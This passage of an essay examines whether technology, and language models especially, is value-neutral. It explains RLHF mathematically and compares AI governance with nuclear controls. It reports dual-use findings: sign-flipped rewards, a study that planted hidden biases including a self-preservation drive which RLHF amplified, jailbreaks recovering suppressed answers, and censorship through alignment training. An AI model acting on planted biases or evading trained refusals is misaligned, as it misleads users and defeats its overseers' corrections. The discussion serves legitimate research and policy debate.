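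The philosopher John Danaher, who explains Morrow's argument in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), is only partly convinced by it. He thinks a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. He also points out that technology can make good behaviour easier. Cheap monitoring, for instance, helps enforce a fishing quota.

Danaher's doubts about blame don't affect the prediction about behaviour. Whether or not the skippers deserve blame, anyone who knows the prices and the people can expect more overfishing once the new gear arrives. Morrow warns against concluding too much from this. Inventors often cannot foresee how people will use their work, and punishing them for every bad outcome would discourage useful inventions. He thinks inventors can more often predict which of several designs for the same invention will do the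 least harm.

### Unequal pulls towards good and evil

The philosopher Luciano Floridi objects to calling technology "neutral". In *On Good and Evil* (2023), an essay for OEB Insights, he compares two balls at rest, one with nothing pushing it and one pushed equally from opposite sides. People who call technology neutral are thinking of the first ball. Floridi argues that every technology resembles the second, because its designers had certain people and uses in mind, and he calls this being "double-charged". The forces are often unequal, as with a child's butter knife, which could hardly kill anyone, or a bayonet, which is a poor tool for spreading food.

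Floridi distinguishes this idea from dual use, which he thinks only describes what people can do with a technology. A supporter and an opponent of nuclear weapons can agree that nuclear power has civilian and military uses but disagree about whether it tends toward good or harm.

He believes that digital technologies, including AI, tend much more strongly towards good when people design them properly. He gives no measurement, and counting good and bad uses could give the opposite answer from adding up the benefit and damage. The condition of proper design also makes the claim hard to test, because one could blame any bad result on bad design.

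A neutralist would say that a bayonet's length and sharpness are physical facts and that the evil lies in wanting to stab somebody. On this view, the "pull" is a figure of speech for what the object makes easy, which is close to Morrow's cost argument. Klenk's *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* (2020) starts from a similar claim, that artefacts make certain actions more likely in given circumstances, but concludes that they do embody values because people have reason to value those properties.

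Floridi also argues that designers bear responsibility because they can shift the balance toward safety, for example with microwave ovens that stop when the door opens or guns that fire only for a verified user. He therefore considers it irresponsible to test chatbots on the public and leave users to bear the consequences under the small print.

### When an object embodies a value

Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a function that expresses the value, needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and has those features for no other reasonable purpose. City benches with high bars between the seats are an example. The bars stop homeless people from lying down, and Miller takes this to be their purpose.

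Whether Moses's bridges pass the test depends on why he built them low. Miller assumes for the sake of argument that Winner's version is true. But if Moses kept the bridges low to save money, as engineers suggested to Joerges, the low clearance had another reasonable purpose and the bridges fail the test.

Pitt also replied that technology carries values only in the trivial sense that every human decision does. Miller answers that objects outlast the decisions behind them. New York could have made its subway accessible to disabled people when it first dug the tunnels, but doing so now would mean digging up much of the system. The subway's design can therefore go on excluding passengers for generations, even though most people have since given up the attitude behind it.

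A neutralist can accept the whole story and describe it as a long-lasting effect. Miller thinks the disagreement is about more than wording, and uses the philosopher Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps to show why. The camps' furnaces had extra chambers for speed and did not keep the ashes of different people apart. If such furnaces are evil in themselves, nobody may ever build them, but if they are neutral, Miller argues, an engineer would have to weigh their possible good uses against the bad ones. This is his least convincing point, because an engineer who knows what a death camp is for already has a decisive reason to refuse, even if the furnaces are neutral.

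### Which arguments apply to a language model

Morrow's cost argument applies to a language model even if its makers never chose how it should behave. Once people can use a base model that writes convincing letters, fraud becomes easier, and so does writing honest letters. How much this matters depends on the model's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do without it. Latour and Verbeek's argument also applies without a deliberate choice by the makers. A fraudster who writes badly and a model that writes well can do together what the fraudster could not do alone, though whether using a model also makes people more willing to cheat is an empirical question. Winner's argument about the bomb would apply only to a model so dangerous that it had to stay under central control, and nobody could impose that control after the weights were published.

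Other arguments are stronger for language models because developers choose a model's tendencies. Winner had to reconstruct Moses's purpose from an interview given decades later, and the tomato harvester had no political purpose. With RLHF, the developers decide which answers to reward. If they train a model to refuse requests for nerve gas recipes, the refusal has no obvious purpose except to prevent harm, so the model passes Miller's test for embodying a value. It would also pass if they trained it to praise a particular government. Miller's point about durability is less certain to apply, since retraining a model costs far less than rebuilding a subway. Floridi's point about responsibility applies readily, because fine-tuning lets developers directly adjust the balance between helpful and harmful uses.

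Pitt's challenge to find the value in the blueprint also has a better answer with language models. Researchers can put the same questions to a model before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers, although nobody can point to a single weight and call it a value. A neutralist can still say that the difference is an effect of what the developers wanted. On that view, the values belong to the people who trained the model, and those values had shaped it before any user typed a request.

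## The case that the danger lies with whoever trains the model

If fine-tuning gives a model its values, whoever sets the goals of the fine-tuning decides those values. This trainer is usually the developer, but it can also be a government that gives the developer orders or someone who modifies a released model. Some researchers think the trainer is a danger that the gun slogan leaves out. When a chatbot refuses to answer a student's question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, it is working as its trainer intended, and the student has done nothing wrong.

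On this view, the methods that make a model safe are also dual-use, because a procedure that teaches a model to withhold a nerve gas recipe can also teach it to withhold historical facts. The mathematics of RLHF explains why the same procedure can do both.

### From preferences to behaviour

The reward model in RLHF turns people's comparisons into a score, r, for each answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They treat the gap between two scores as the log odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other. The probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is then

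1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>).

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses A over B is 50%. If A scores 2 points more, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

Training the language model on the score alone would ruin its text, because the reward model is reliable only for the kind of writing it learned from. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this training, which researchers call the reference model. The training tries to maximise

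average reward − β × divergence from the reference model.

The divergence is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the answers the new model gives, so it is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence. With a small β, training on the reward can change the model more.

This trade-off has an exact solution. At the best point, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That can only be true if r − β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) has the same value for every answer to a given request. Rearranging gives

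new probability = old probability × e<sup>r/β</sup> ÷ Z,

where Z is the sum of old probability × e<sup>r/β</sup> over all possible answers and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *FlipGuard* (2024), a paper about answers that get worse during fine-tuning, credits the result to several earlier works, the oldest from 2007. Real training only approaches this ideal.

Suppose the reference model refuses a request for a nerve gas recipe half the time and complies the other half. The reward model gives refusal +1 and compliance −1, and β is 0.5. Refusal then has a weight of 0.5 × e<sup>2</sup>, or about 3.69, and compliance has a weight of 0.5 × e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 0.07. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3.76, raises refusal to about 98% and cuts compliance to about 2%.

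If the people comparing answers instead mark compliance as better, compliance gets +1, refusal gets −1, and compliance rises to 98%. The reference model, the value of β and the training program stay the same. The formula has a term for what the trainer rewards but none for whether the goal is good.

In the first version, training makes compliance rare but does not remove it. Someone who made the request 100 times would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one recipe. A model that always refused would score lower on the formula, 0.653 instead of 0.662, because the average reward would rise from 0.96 to 1 but the penalty would grow by more. A smaller β would make compliance much rarer but would never bring it to zero.

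If a model has zero probability of producing a working recipe, rewarding recipes cannot raise it, because training multiplies the probability an answer already has. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so strong training can still make answers that were once very rare more likely.

Trainers do not control everything that RLHF teaches, since a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, exploited this. They prepared a small model so that, when a request contained the words "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human judges, then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. After RLHF on those rankings, the share of test answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to nearly 100%. Yet when two answers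 were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it was not favoring the word itself.

Hahm and colleagues planted nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation. All nine grew stronger when the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. A well-meaning company that builds on somebody else's model could therefore strengthen a bias that an earlier trainer had hidden in it. The effect depends on the biased answers being better in other ways, and it disappeared when the researchers made the biased and unbiased answers equally good.

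### A reversed sign

Researchers have already reversed a reward by accident. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue passages from books in a chosen style, such as a positive tone. They needed only 5,000 human comparisons to train a model whose positive continuations people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. At one point, a bug flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards whatever people had rated worst. Reversing the whole formula would normally produce gibberish, because it also turns the penalty for drifting away from ordinary language into a reward. But the bug flipped the penalty's sign a second time, so the model was still penalised for drifting.

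GPT-2 kept writing fluent English, but it soon wrote only sexually explicit text, which the instructions had told people to rate very low. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the training had finished. The model was too weak for this to matter much, but nobody had needed to collect bad examples or plan a bad outcome, because the ratings that showed what people wanted also showed what they didn't want.

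Drug-discovery scientists have deliberately made a similar change. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina and colleagues, describes software that proposes new molecules and normally penalises those it predicts to be toxic. As an exercise for a security conference, the team had it reward toxicity instead, and it proposed many molecules that it predicted would be highly poisonous. The software was not a language model, and the team made none of the molecules, which would have taken materials and laboratory skill. Still, they had made only a small change to a tool they already used to find medicines.

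### What the developers of RLHF said in 2022

The researchers who turned RLHF into a practical method wrote about its dangers at the time. In the Anthropic paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say there is "very legitimate concern" that these techniques could serve censorship, fraud and misinformation. They also worry about ordinary businesses that train a model both to persuade people and to keep them engaged. They note that anyone who can optimise a model for harmlessness can "flip the sign" to make it harmful, and they cite the GPT-2 bug as a case where this had happened.

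Anthropic's harmlessness data shows how small a change separates training a model to be harmless from training it to do harm. To collect the data, the company asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and to choose the more harmful of two answers at each turn. The developers then treated the chosen answer as the worse one. Someone who used the same data without that reversal would be training a model to do harm.

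Yet Bai and colleagues also urge researchers to share such data. They accept that people can use language models for harm but write that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". That claim is hard to reconcile with their remark about flipping the sign. Sharing may still be the right policy, because other teams need the data to test and improve safety methods, and a trainer with bad aims could collect a few thousand comparisons anyway.

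Ouyang and colleagues warn that, even without any reversal, a model that is better at following people's intentions is also easier to misuse, for instance to write convincing misinformation or abuse. They gave InstructGPT and the older GPT-3 a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. When the prompt also asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

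RLHF had made the model more obedient, which was good or bad depending on the request. OpenAI had knowingly let the model carry out harmful requests, and noted that the same techniques could teach it to refuse some of them. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than models trained to be both helpful and harmless. Developers now routinely train their models to refuse harmful requests, so the toxic-text result does not describe current products. But it does show that the outcome of a user's harmful request also depends on what the trainer chose to reward.

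Ouyang and colleagues also discuss whose preferences InstructGPT learned. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, compared answers to requests from OpenAI's customers, following instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that these were the right people to ask, and they say that no model can match everyone's preferences at once.

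Whoever chooses how a model should behave can train it to behave that way with little additional computation. The RLHF training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

### Censorship and manipulation

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann (2026) accuse their own field of unintentionally equipping censors. They compare alignment research to nuclear physics and call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools". Calling the methods purpose-agnostic is close to the value-neutrality thesis, applied to the training method instead of the finished model.

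The paper describes two kinds of harm. Censorship makes information unavailable, and manipulation distorts what users believe, often without their noticing. Since all alignment suppresses or changes some output, the paper counts it as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. Refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square is clearly misuse under the first criterion. The second is vaguer and might also cover a chatbot that quietly favours its maker's products.

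Ball and Hackemann divide a trainer's control over a model into three stages and compare what each one requires.

| | Filtering the pre-training data | Fine-tuning, including RLHF | Controls while the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pre-training pipeline | Model weights | Running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Technical expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
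| Ease of making changes | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The RLHF formula helps explain the last row. Filtering the pre-training data can bring an answer's probability before RLHF close to zero, so later rewards can do little to raise it. Fine-tuning makes an answer rare but leaves it in the model, so a clever prompt or more training may bring it back. A filter on the running system only stops the answer from reaching the user, without changing the weights.

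China provides examples of all three. Rules that came into force in August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese companies use keyword lists to remove problematic material from their training data. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models on approved text.

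For the fine-tuning stage, the paper cites 2024 reporting that the country's internet regulator requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives safe answers, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. At the last stage, journalists from the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model called Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had flagged the answer.

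These controls also affect models trained outside China. Several studies found that Western models give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, and Ball and Hackemann attribute this to the Chinese government's influence over the text available in that language. If they are right, a government can shape a model without giving orders to its trainer, who may not know it has happened.

Their main example of a company's influence is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and the chatbot's tone soon changed. It also promoted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. After the company told Grok to be more "politically incorrect", it praised Hitler and cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll.

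The Grok changes apparently came from the system prompt, so they are evidence about an owner's power over a chatbot but not about RLHF. The Chinese refusal lists are better evidence about RLHF, although a company could satisfy the regulator with a filter instead of fine-tuning. The cases are strong evidence that governments and owners use their control over models for political ends, but weaker evidence about how much RLHF adds to older tools of censorship. It plausibly adds something, because a trained model can recognise a forbidden subject even when a user describes it without using any word on a keyword list.

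Ball and Hackemann think the danger is growing because more people get their information from AI. In a survey of six countries, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. A handful of companies, mainly American and Chinese, supply most of the models. A company that wants to sell in China has to follow Chinese rules, and applying the strictest country's rules everywhere may be cheaper than training a separate model for each market.

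### Remedies and objections

The paper's first remedy is for companies to show independent auditors their training data, methods and policies, so that outsiders could see what a model had learned to refuse. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that this cannot work where the government is the censor, so they also want standard tests that outsiders can run without the company's help. Existing tests mostly cover one country or the left-right divide, and the paper calls for tests that cover many countries and also measure authoritarian leanings.

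They also want competition among many models, because no single model can be neutral on everything and users need alternatives. LeCun makes a similar case for open models. However, competition does little for people in a country that blocks the alternatives, and every additional developer of a capable model is another trainer who might be careless or malicious. A government worried about biological weapons may therefore prefer a few closely supervised companies, which is the concentration of power that worries Ball and Hackemann.

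Their remaining proposals are that schools teach people how to spot a censored or slanted answer, and that researchers write honestly about how others could abuse their methods. ICML's guidelines let authors address the societal implications of their work in one standard sentence if those implications are well established.

Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They cite reported suicides linked to chatbots with missing or faulty alignment, the help criminals could get from models without safeguards, and the greater damage badly aligned systems could do as they act more independently. They also discuss the libertarian case for stopping, which holds that adults should decide for themselves what to read and uses the same comparison with Microsoft Word that Howard used. On this view, jailbreaks help safeguard freedom, like the VPNs people use to get around internet censorship.

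The mathematics gives that idea some support, since RLHF leaves a suppressed answer in the model, where a jailbreak can recover it. But the jailbreak that recovers a banned account of what happened in 1989 may also recover a recipe for a weapon. Research that strengthens refusals makes both harder to recover.

Other critics think the paper exaggerates, because governments can censor AI without alignment methods, for instance by banning foreign models, as China does. The paper doesn't reply to this directly, but a ban is visible to everyone it affects, while people who get a subtly slanted answer may never learn that anything is missing. Critics also point to laws and courts that protect free speech in democracies. Ball and Hackemann answer that such laws need governments able and willing to enforce them, and that many countries have none. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably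 stop the government from ordering a company to censor its model, but it may protect a company that chooses to slant its model.

### Whether alignment work speeds AI up

Alignment research could also be harmful even if every trainer using it had good intentions. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) makes this argument about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any intellectual task. Early chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for customers, governments and the press to accept. ChatGPT's success helped set off a race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen expects better alignment methods to have the same effect, because they make each new generation of models easier to sell.

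Nielsen adds that the techniques will spread beyond the companies that developed them, and that militaries, intelligence agencies and criminals will build their own versions with fewer restrictions. Nielsen also thinks unrestricted systems are easier to build than aligned ones, since "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, while people disagree about which knowledge a model should withhold. In Nielsen's view, the basic problem is the destructive power such systems would give whoever controls them, so well-behaved models from a few companies would not be enough. Nielsen would rather people strengthened government, public institutions and defences against dangerous technologies. Nielsen suspects that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction more likely, but hopes to be wrong.

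Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, had already considered the charge in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He defends the work as a necessary first step, because researchers cannot easily study the harder problems of alignment until they have tried the basic solutions. He also thinks RLHF mattered less to commercial success than critics believe, because training a model to imitate good conversations works nearly as well and other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He roughly estimates that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

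A critic in the comments replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile behaviour. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, but the comparison depends on this, and it is an outsider's guess. Christiano noted that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that OpenAI had made ChatGPT much easier for the public to use.

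Christiano and the critic ended up closer than they began. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen. Both figures are guesses, and they cover all of ChatGPT, not just RLHF. They also don't address Nielsen's other concern, that people with different aims will reuse the techniques, which would be a problem even if alignment research had not sped AI up at all.

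## What the comparison with nuclear energy shows and where it breaks down

People compare AI with nuclear physics both to warn about AI and to defend it. Ball and Hackemann use the comparison to warn that alignment methods can serve censors. Defenders of AI point out that the same discoveries about the atom led to both power stations and bombs. They argue that the physics therefore cannot be what is wrong with the bomb, and that the fault lies with the people who chose to build it. Likewise, they argue, the fault for any harm from AI lies with the people who misuse it.

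The argument is right to blame users, since only people decide how to use nuclear technology. But nuclear policy has never followed the conclusion its defenders usually draw, that governments should punish misuse and leave the technology alone. From 1946 onwards, policymakers looked for controls that would work regardless of what a reactor's owner intended.

### Controls that ignore the owner's purpose

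In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the thinking. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, and they included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) considered the obvious plan, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they don't.

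They rejected it because a reactor that runs on uranium turns some of it into plutonium, which can fuel another reactor or a bomb. If a country may use the plutonium for power but not for weapons, only its good faith and inspections keep it from making a bomb, and the consultants concluded that no system of inspection could make this reasonably secure. They proposed that an international agency own all the uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the law, whatever they meant to do with the ore. The consultants called such a mine a "red light" because nobody would have to wait for evidence of misuse.

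The United States proposed a version of this scheme, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. The plan failed and an arms race followed, as Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

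In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly, President Eisenhower (1953) made a smaller proposal, under which governments would contribute uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency. The agency would guard the stock against seizure and allocate it to medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower thought it an advantage that this could begin without the suspicion that a worldwide inspection system would arouse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but inspection became a much larger part of its work than storing and supplying nuclear material. Meanwhile the United States declassified a good deal of reactor technology, and countries began to export it.

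The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made inspection a condition of that trade. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and forbids members to supply such countries with material or specialised equipment unless safeguards apply. Under safeguards, a country keeps accounts of its material, and inspectors use visits and instruments to check that none has gone missing. They check even countries that only want electricity, because a secret weapons programme could draw on the same material.

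The treaty also distinguishes between users. It lets states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, and does not require them to accept safeguards. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), members still disagree about how far the right to peaceful technology extends. So nuclear policy has always considered who holds the technology, but has not relied on the holder's stated purpose.

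Canada gave India a research reactor called CIRUS, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. In return, India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only" (quoted in Abraham and Ramana). The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes the safeguards in the Canadian agreement as minimal. In May 1974, India carried out its first nuclear test with a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

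Whether India broke its promise depends on what "peaceful" meant. According to a State Department cable, Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, Washington told India in 1970 that it would not accept explosives as a peaceful use of the plutonium. India had insisted on the freedom to pursue any peaceful purpose, including explosives. This reading was less strange than it now sounds, since Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India never signed, provides for sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. But Abraham and Ramana point out that there is no inherent technical difference between a peaceful explosion and a military one. The word described the Indian government's stated intention, which nobody could check by examining the device.

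India's leaders were responsible for the test, but the suppliers responded by changing what they would sell. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) recounts that Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to the group's own history, the 1974 test showed that people could misuse technology transferred for peaceful purposes. Its 1975 guidelines listed items that a supplier could export only under IAEA safeguards and called for restraint in selling the most sensitive technologies, such as enrichment. George Vest, a US official who helped found the group, thought the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country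 from developing the technology itself.

### The attempt to make nuclear material safe

The consultants of 1946 had also hoped for fuel that would run a reactor but not a bomb. The treatment, which they called "denaturing", mixed bomb material with another isotope of the same element, meaning atoms with the same chemistry but a different number of neutrons. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes, so a thief could not easily remove the additive.

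Denaturing let the consultants divide nuclear work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. Private companies or national governments could do the safe work, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors. With some supervision, they could also run large power stations on denatured fuel. If a government seized the fuel from one of these stations, it might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. Safety would then no longer depend on "the motivation of the operators". But the denatured fuel had to come from dangerous plants, all of which the consultants wanted the international agency to run. They estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one.

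Newspaper readers got the impression that scientists could make nuclear material unusable in bombs by "denaturing" it with an additive. Within a month, twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, issued a correction. According to their statement in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a smaller version of the wartime plant at Oak Ridge could remove the additive. Building such a plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years, or only months if the plant already existed. Denaturing could help a wider system of control, they wrote, but it "cannot of itself eliminate the dangers of atomic warfare".

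Even this modest hope was too optimistic for plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more of the unwanted isotopes than weapons-grade plutonium does. The government declassified this in 1977, according to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. The department's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) concludes that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon, although some are less convenient.

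Denaturing works better for uranium. Most power stations run on fuel in which only about 5% of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nobody can make a bomb from that without enriching it further. But further enrichment takes less work than the percentages suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. A plant that keeps all 7 has to remove 860 of the other atoms to reach 5%, and only about 132 more to reach the 93% that weapon designers prefer.

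Real plants lose some uranium-235 during enrichment, and the effort is not strictly proportional to the number of atoms removed. The physicist John Holdren does the full calculation in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* and finds that 71% of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done by the time it reaches reactor grade. At 20% enrichment, which some research reactors use, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the share at about 90%.

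Enrichment plants therefore raise the same problem as CIRUS. Holdren calculates that the centrifuges that supply one large power station could instead enrich uranium for roughly 15 to 30 simple bombs a year. He thinks Iran most likely built its plants for several reasons, including a weapons option and insurance against losing its foreign fuel supply. An inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium but cannot determine which of those purposes the plants will end up serving.

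Trained refusals in a language model are a kind of denaturing, because they leave the ability in place and anyone with the weights can try to remove the refusals. The scientists of 1946 judged their additive by how long it would take to remove and what equipment that would require, and it is sensible to judge refusals the same way.

### The two technologies point by point

The defence of AI needs the two technologies to be alike, and in several respects they are not.

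| | Nuclear energy | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Do peaceful and harmful products differ physically? | Partly: inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium, but reactor plutonium can also go into a bomb | No: the same weights can help to repair a program or attack it |
| Is there a scarce, detectable material? | Yes, uranium | Advanced chips are scarce for now, but harder to detect |
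| How easy is it to copy? | Every bomb needs its own nuclear material | Copying a file costs almost nothing |
| How costly is the last step to harm? | High: further enrichment or plutonium extraction, then building the weapon | Very low for fraud, often low for hacking, higher for biological weapons |
| Who can take that step? | In practice, states | Many individuals and groups |

A chapter of the 1946 *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, available on the website Atomic Archive, states that controlling atomic energy would be "vastly more difficult" if it came from clay or iron. Because it came from uranium, which occurs in high concentrations in relatively few places, an agency could hope to watch them all. In this respect, language models are more like clay than uranium, because their raw materials, text and computers, are widely available.

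Copying is a bigger difference between the two technologies. Nuclear policy can let much scientific knowledge circulate because someone who understands fission still needs fissile material to build a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises members the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific information and applies its safeguards to material, although suppliers became warier of sharing know-how after 1974 and weapon designs have always been secret. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets both the knowledge and a machine that applies it, and can pass both on to a thousand other people. LeCun's complaint that limits on models block "the spread of knowledge" is therefore only half right, because those limits also block the spread of the machine.

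*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) rejects the whole comparison. It points out that having more physics graduates also makes it easier for a country to build a bomb, yet nobody regulates degrees the way governments regulate weapons. That is a good reason not to panic over every fact a chatbot can provide. But a graduate takes years to train and can refuse to work for a terrorist, whereas someone can copy a model in minutes and try to train the refusals out of it.

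A government could keep a dangerous ability scarce only until someone published a model that has it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda from a meeting in Singapore, estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Governments have never faced this problem with enriched uranium, because it can't be copied the way a published model can.

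With AI, the work left between a model's output and actual harm varies more than the nuclear comparison suggests. A fraudster only has to send the letter a model has written, but a biological weapon still takes materials and laboratory work, so there are places to intervene outside the model. The Singapore agenda's priorities include worldwide screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would catch a dangerous order whichever model the customer had consulted. For biology, DNA suppliers may be a better counterpart to the uranium mine than anything in a data centre, but fraud has no such supplier.

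The range of people who can take this last step also differs. Kissinger's advisers warned in 1974 that "even subnational groups" might one day threaten the United States with nuclear violence, but the states that have built bombs used large industrial programmes. Treaties suit a problem that involves a few dozen governments. They are less effective against an individual who wants to do harm with a downloaded model, except by limiting which models are available to download.

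### Whether chips can play the part of uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to a scarce material. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Hatz describes several proposals that would use this bottleneck, including *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's speech. Participating countries would regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together keep chips and other essential inputs from countries that stayed out. Baker, whose work is also in the review, studies how inspectors verify nuclear treaties and thinks that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable if governments focus on hardware and start developing the methods early.

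Chips are poor stand-ins for uranium, though. They are harder to find because they give off no radiation, and AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite export controls. Chips also don't become part of the product. A bomb contains its uranium, so ten bombs need ten times as much as one, but a chip that has trained one model can train another. The finished model runs on other chips, in as many copies as people have hardware for. In this respect chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and the weights are like enriched uranium that can be duplicated for free.

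The number of chips needed also falls as methods improve. Suppose training a model with some dangerous skill takes 64,000 chips this year, and the number halves every year. Inspectors who watch every site with more than 10,000 chips would miss such a project after three years, when 8,000 would be enough. After six years, it would take only 1,000. The inspectors could lower their threshold, but then they would have to visit many more harmless sites.

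Something similar happened with uranium enrichment. The consultants of 1946 noted that the Oak Ridge plants were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". The centrifuge later allowed smaller plants that used far less power. Nuclear controls survived the change because a bomb still needed uranium. Chip controls have no equivalent fallback once a model is public. They can still delay the next dangerous model and show governments who could train it. The delay is valuable if somebody uses it, for instance to repair software that the model could attack.

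### Calls for an atomic agency for AI

When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he recommended an international institution for AI, with the IAEA as a guide. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on the same scale. According to Hatz's review, supporters want such a body to set safety standards, do technical research and check that countries comply.

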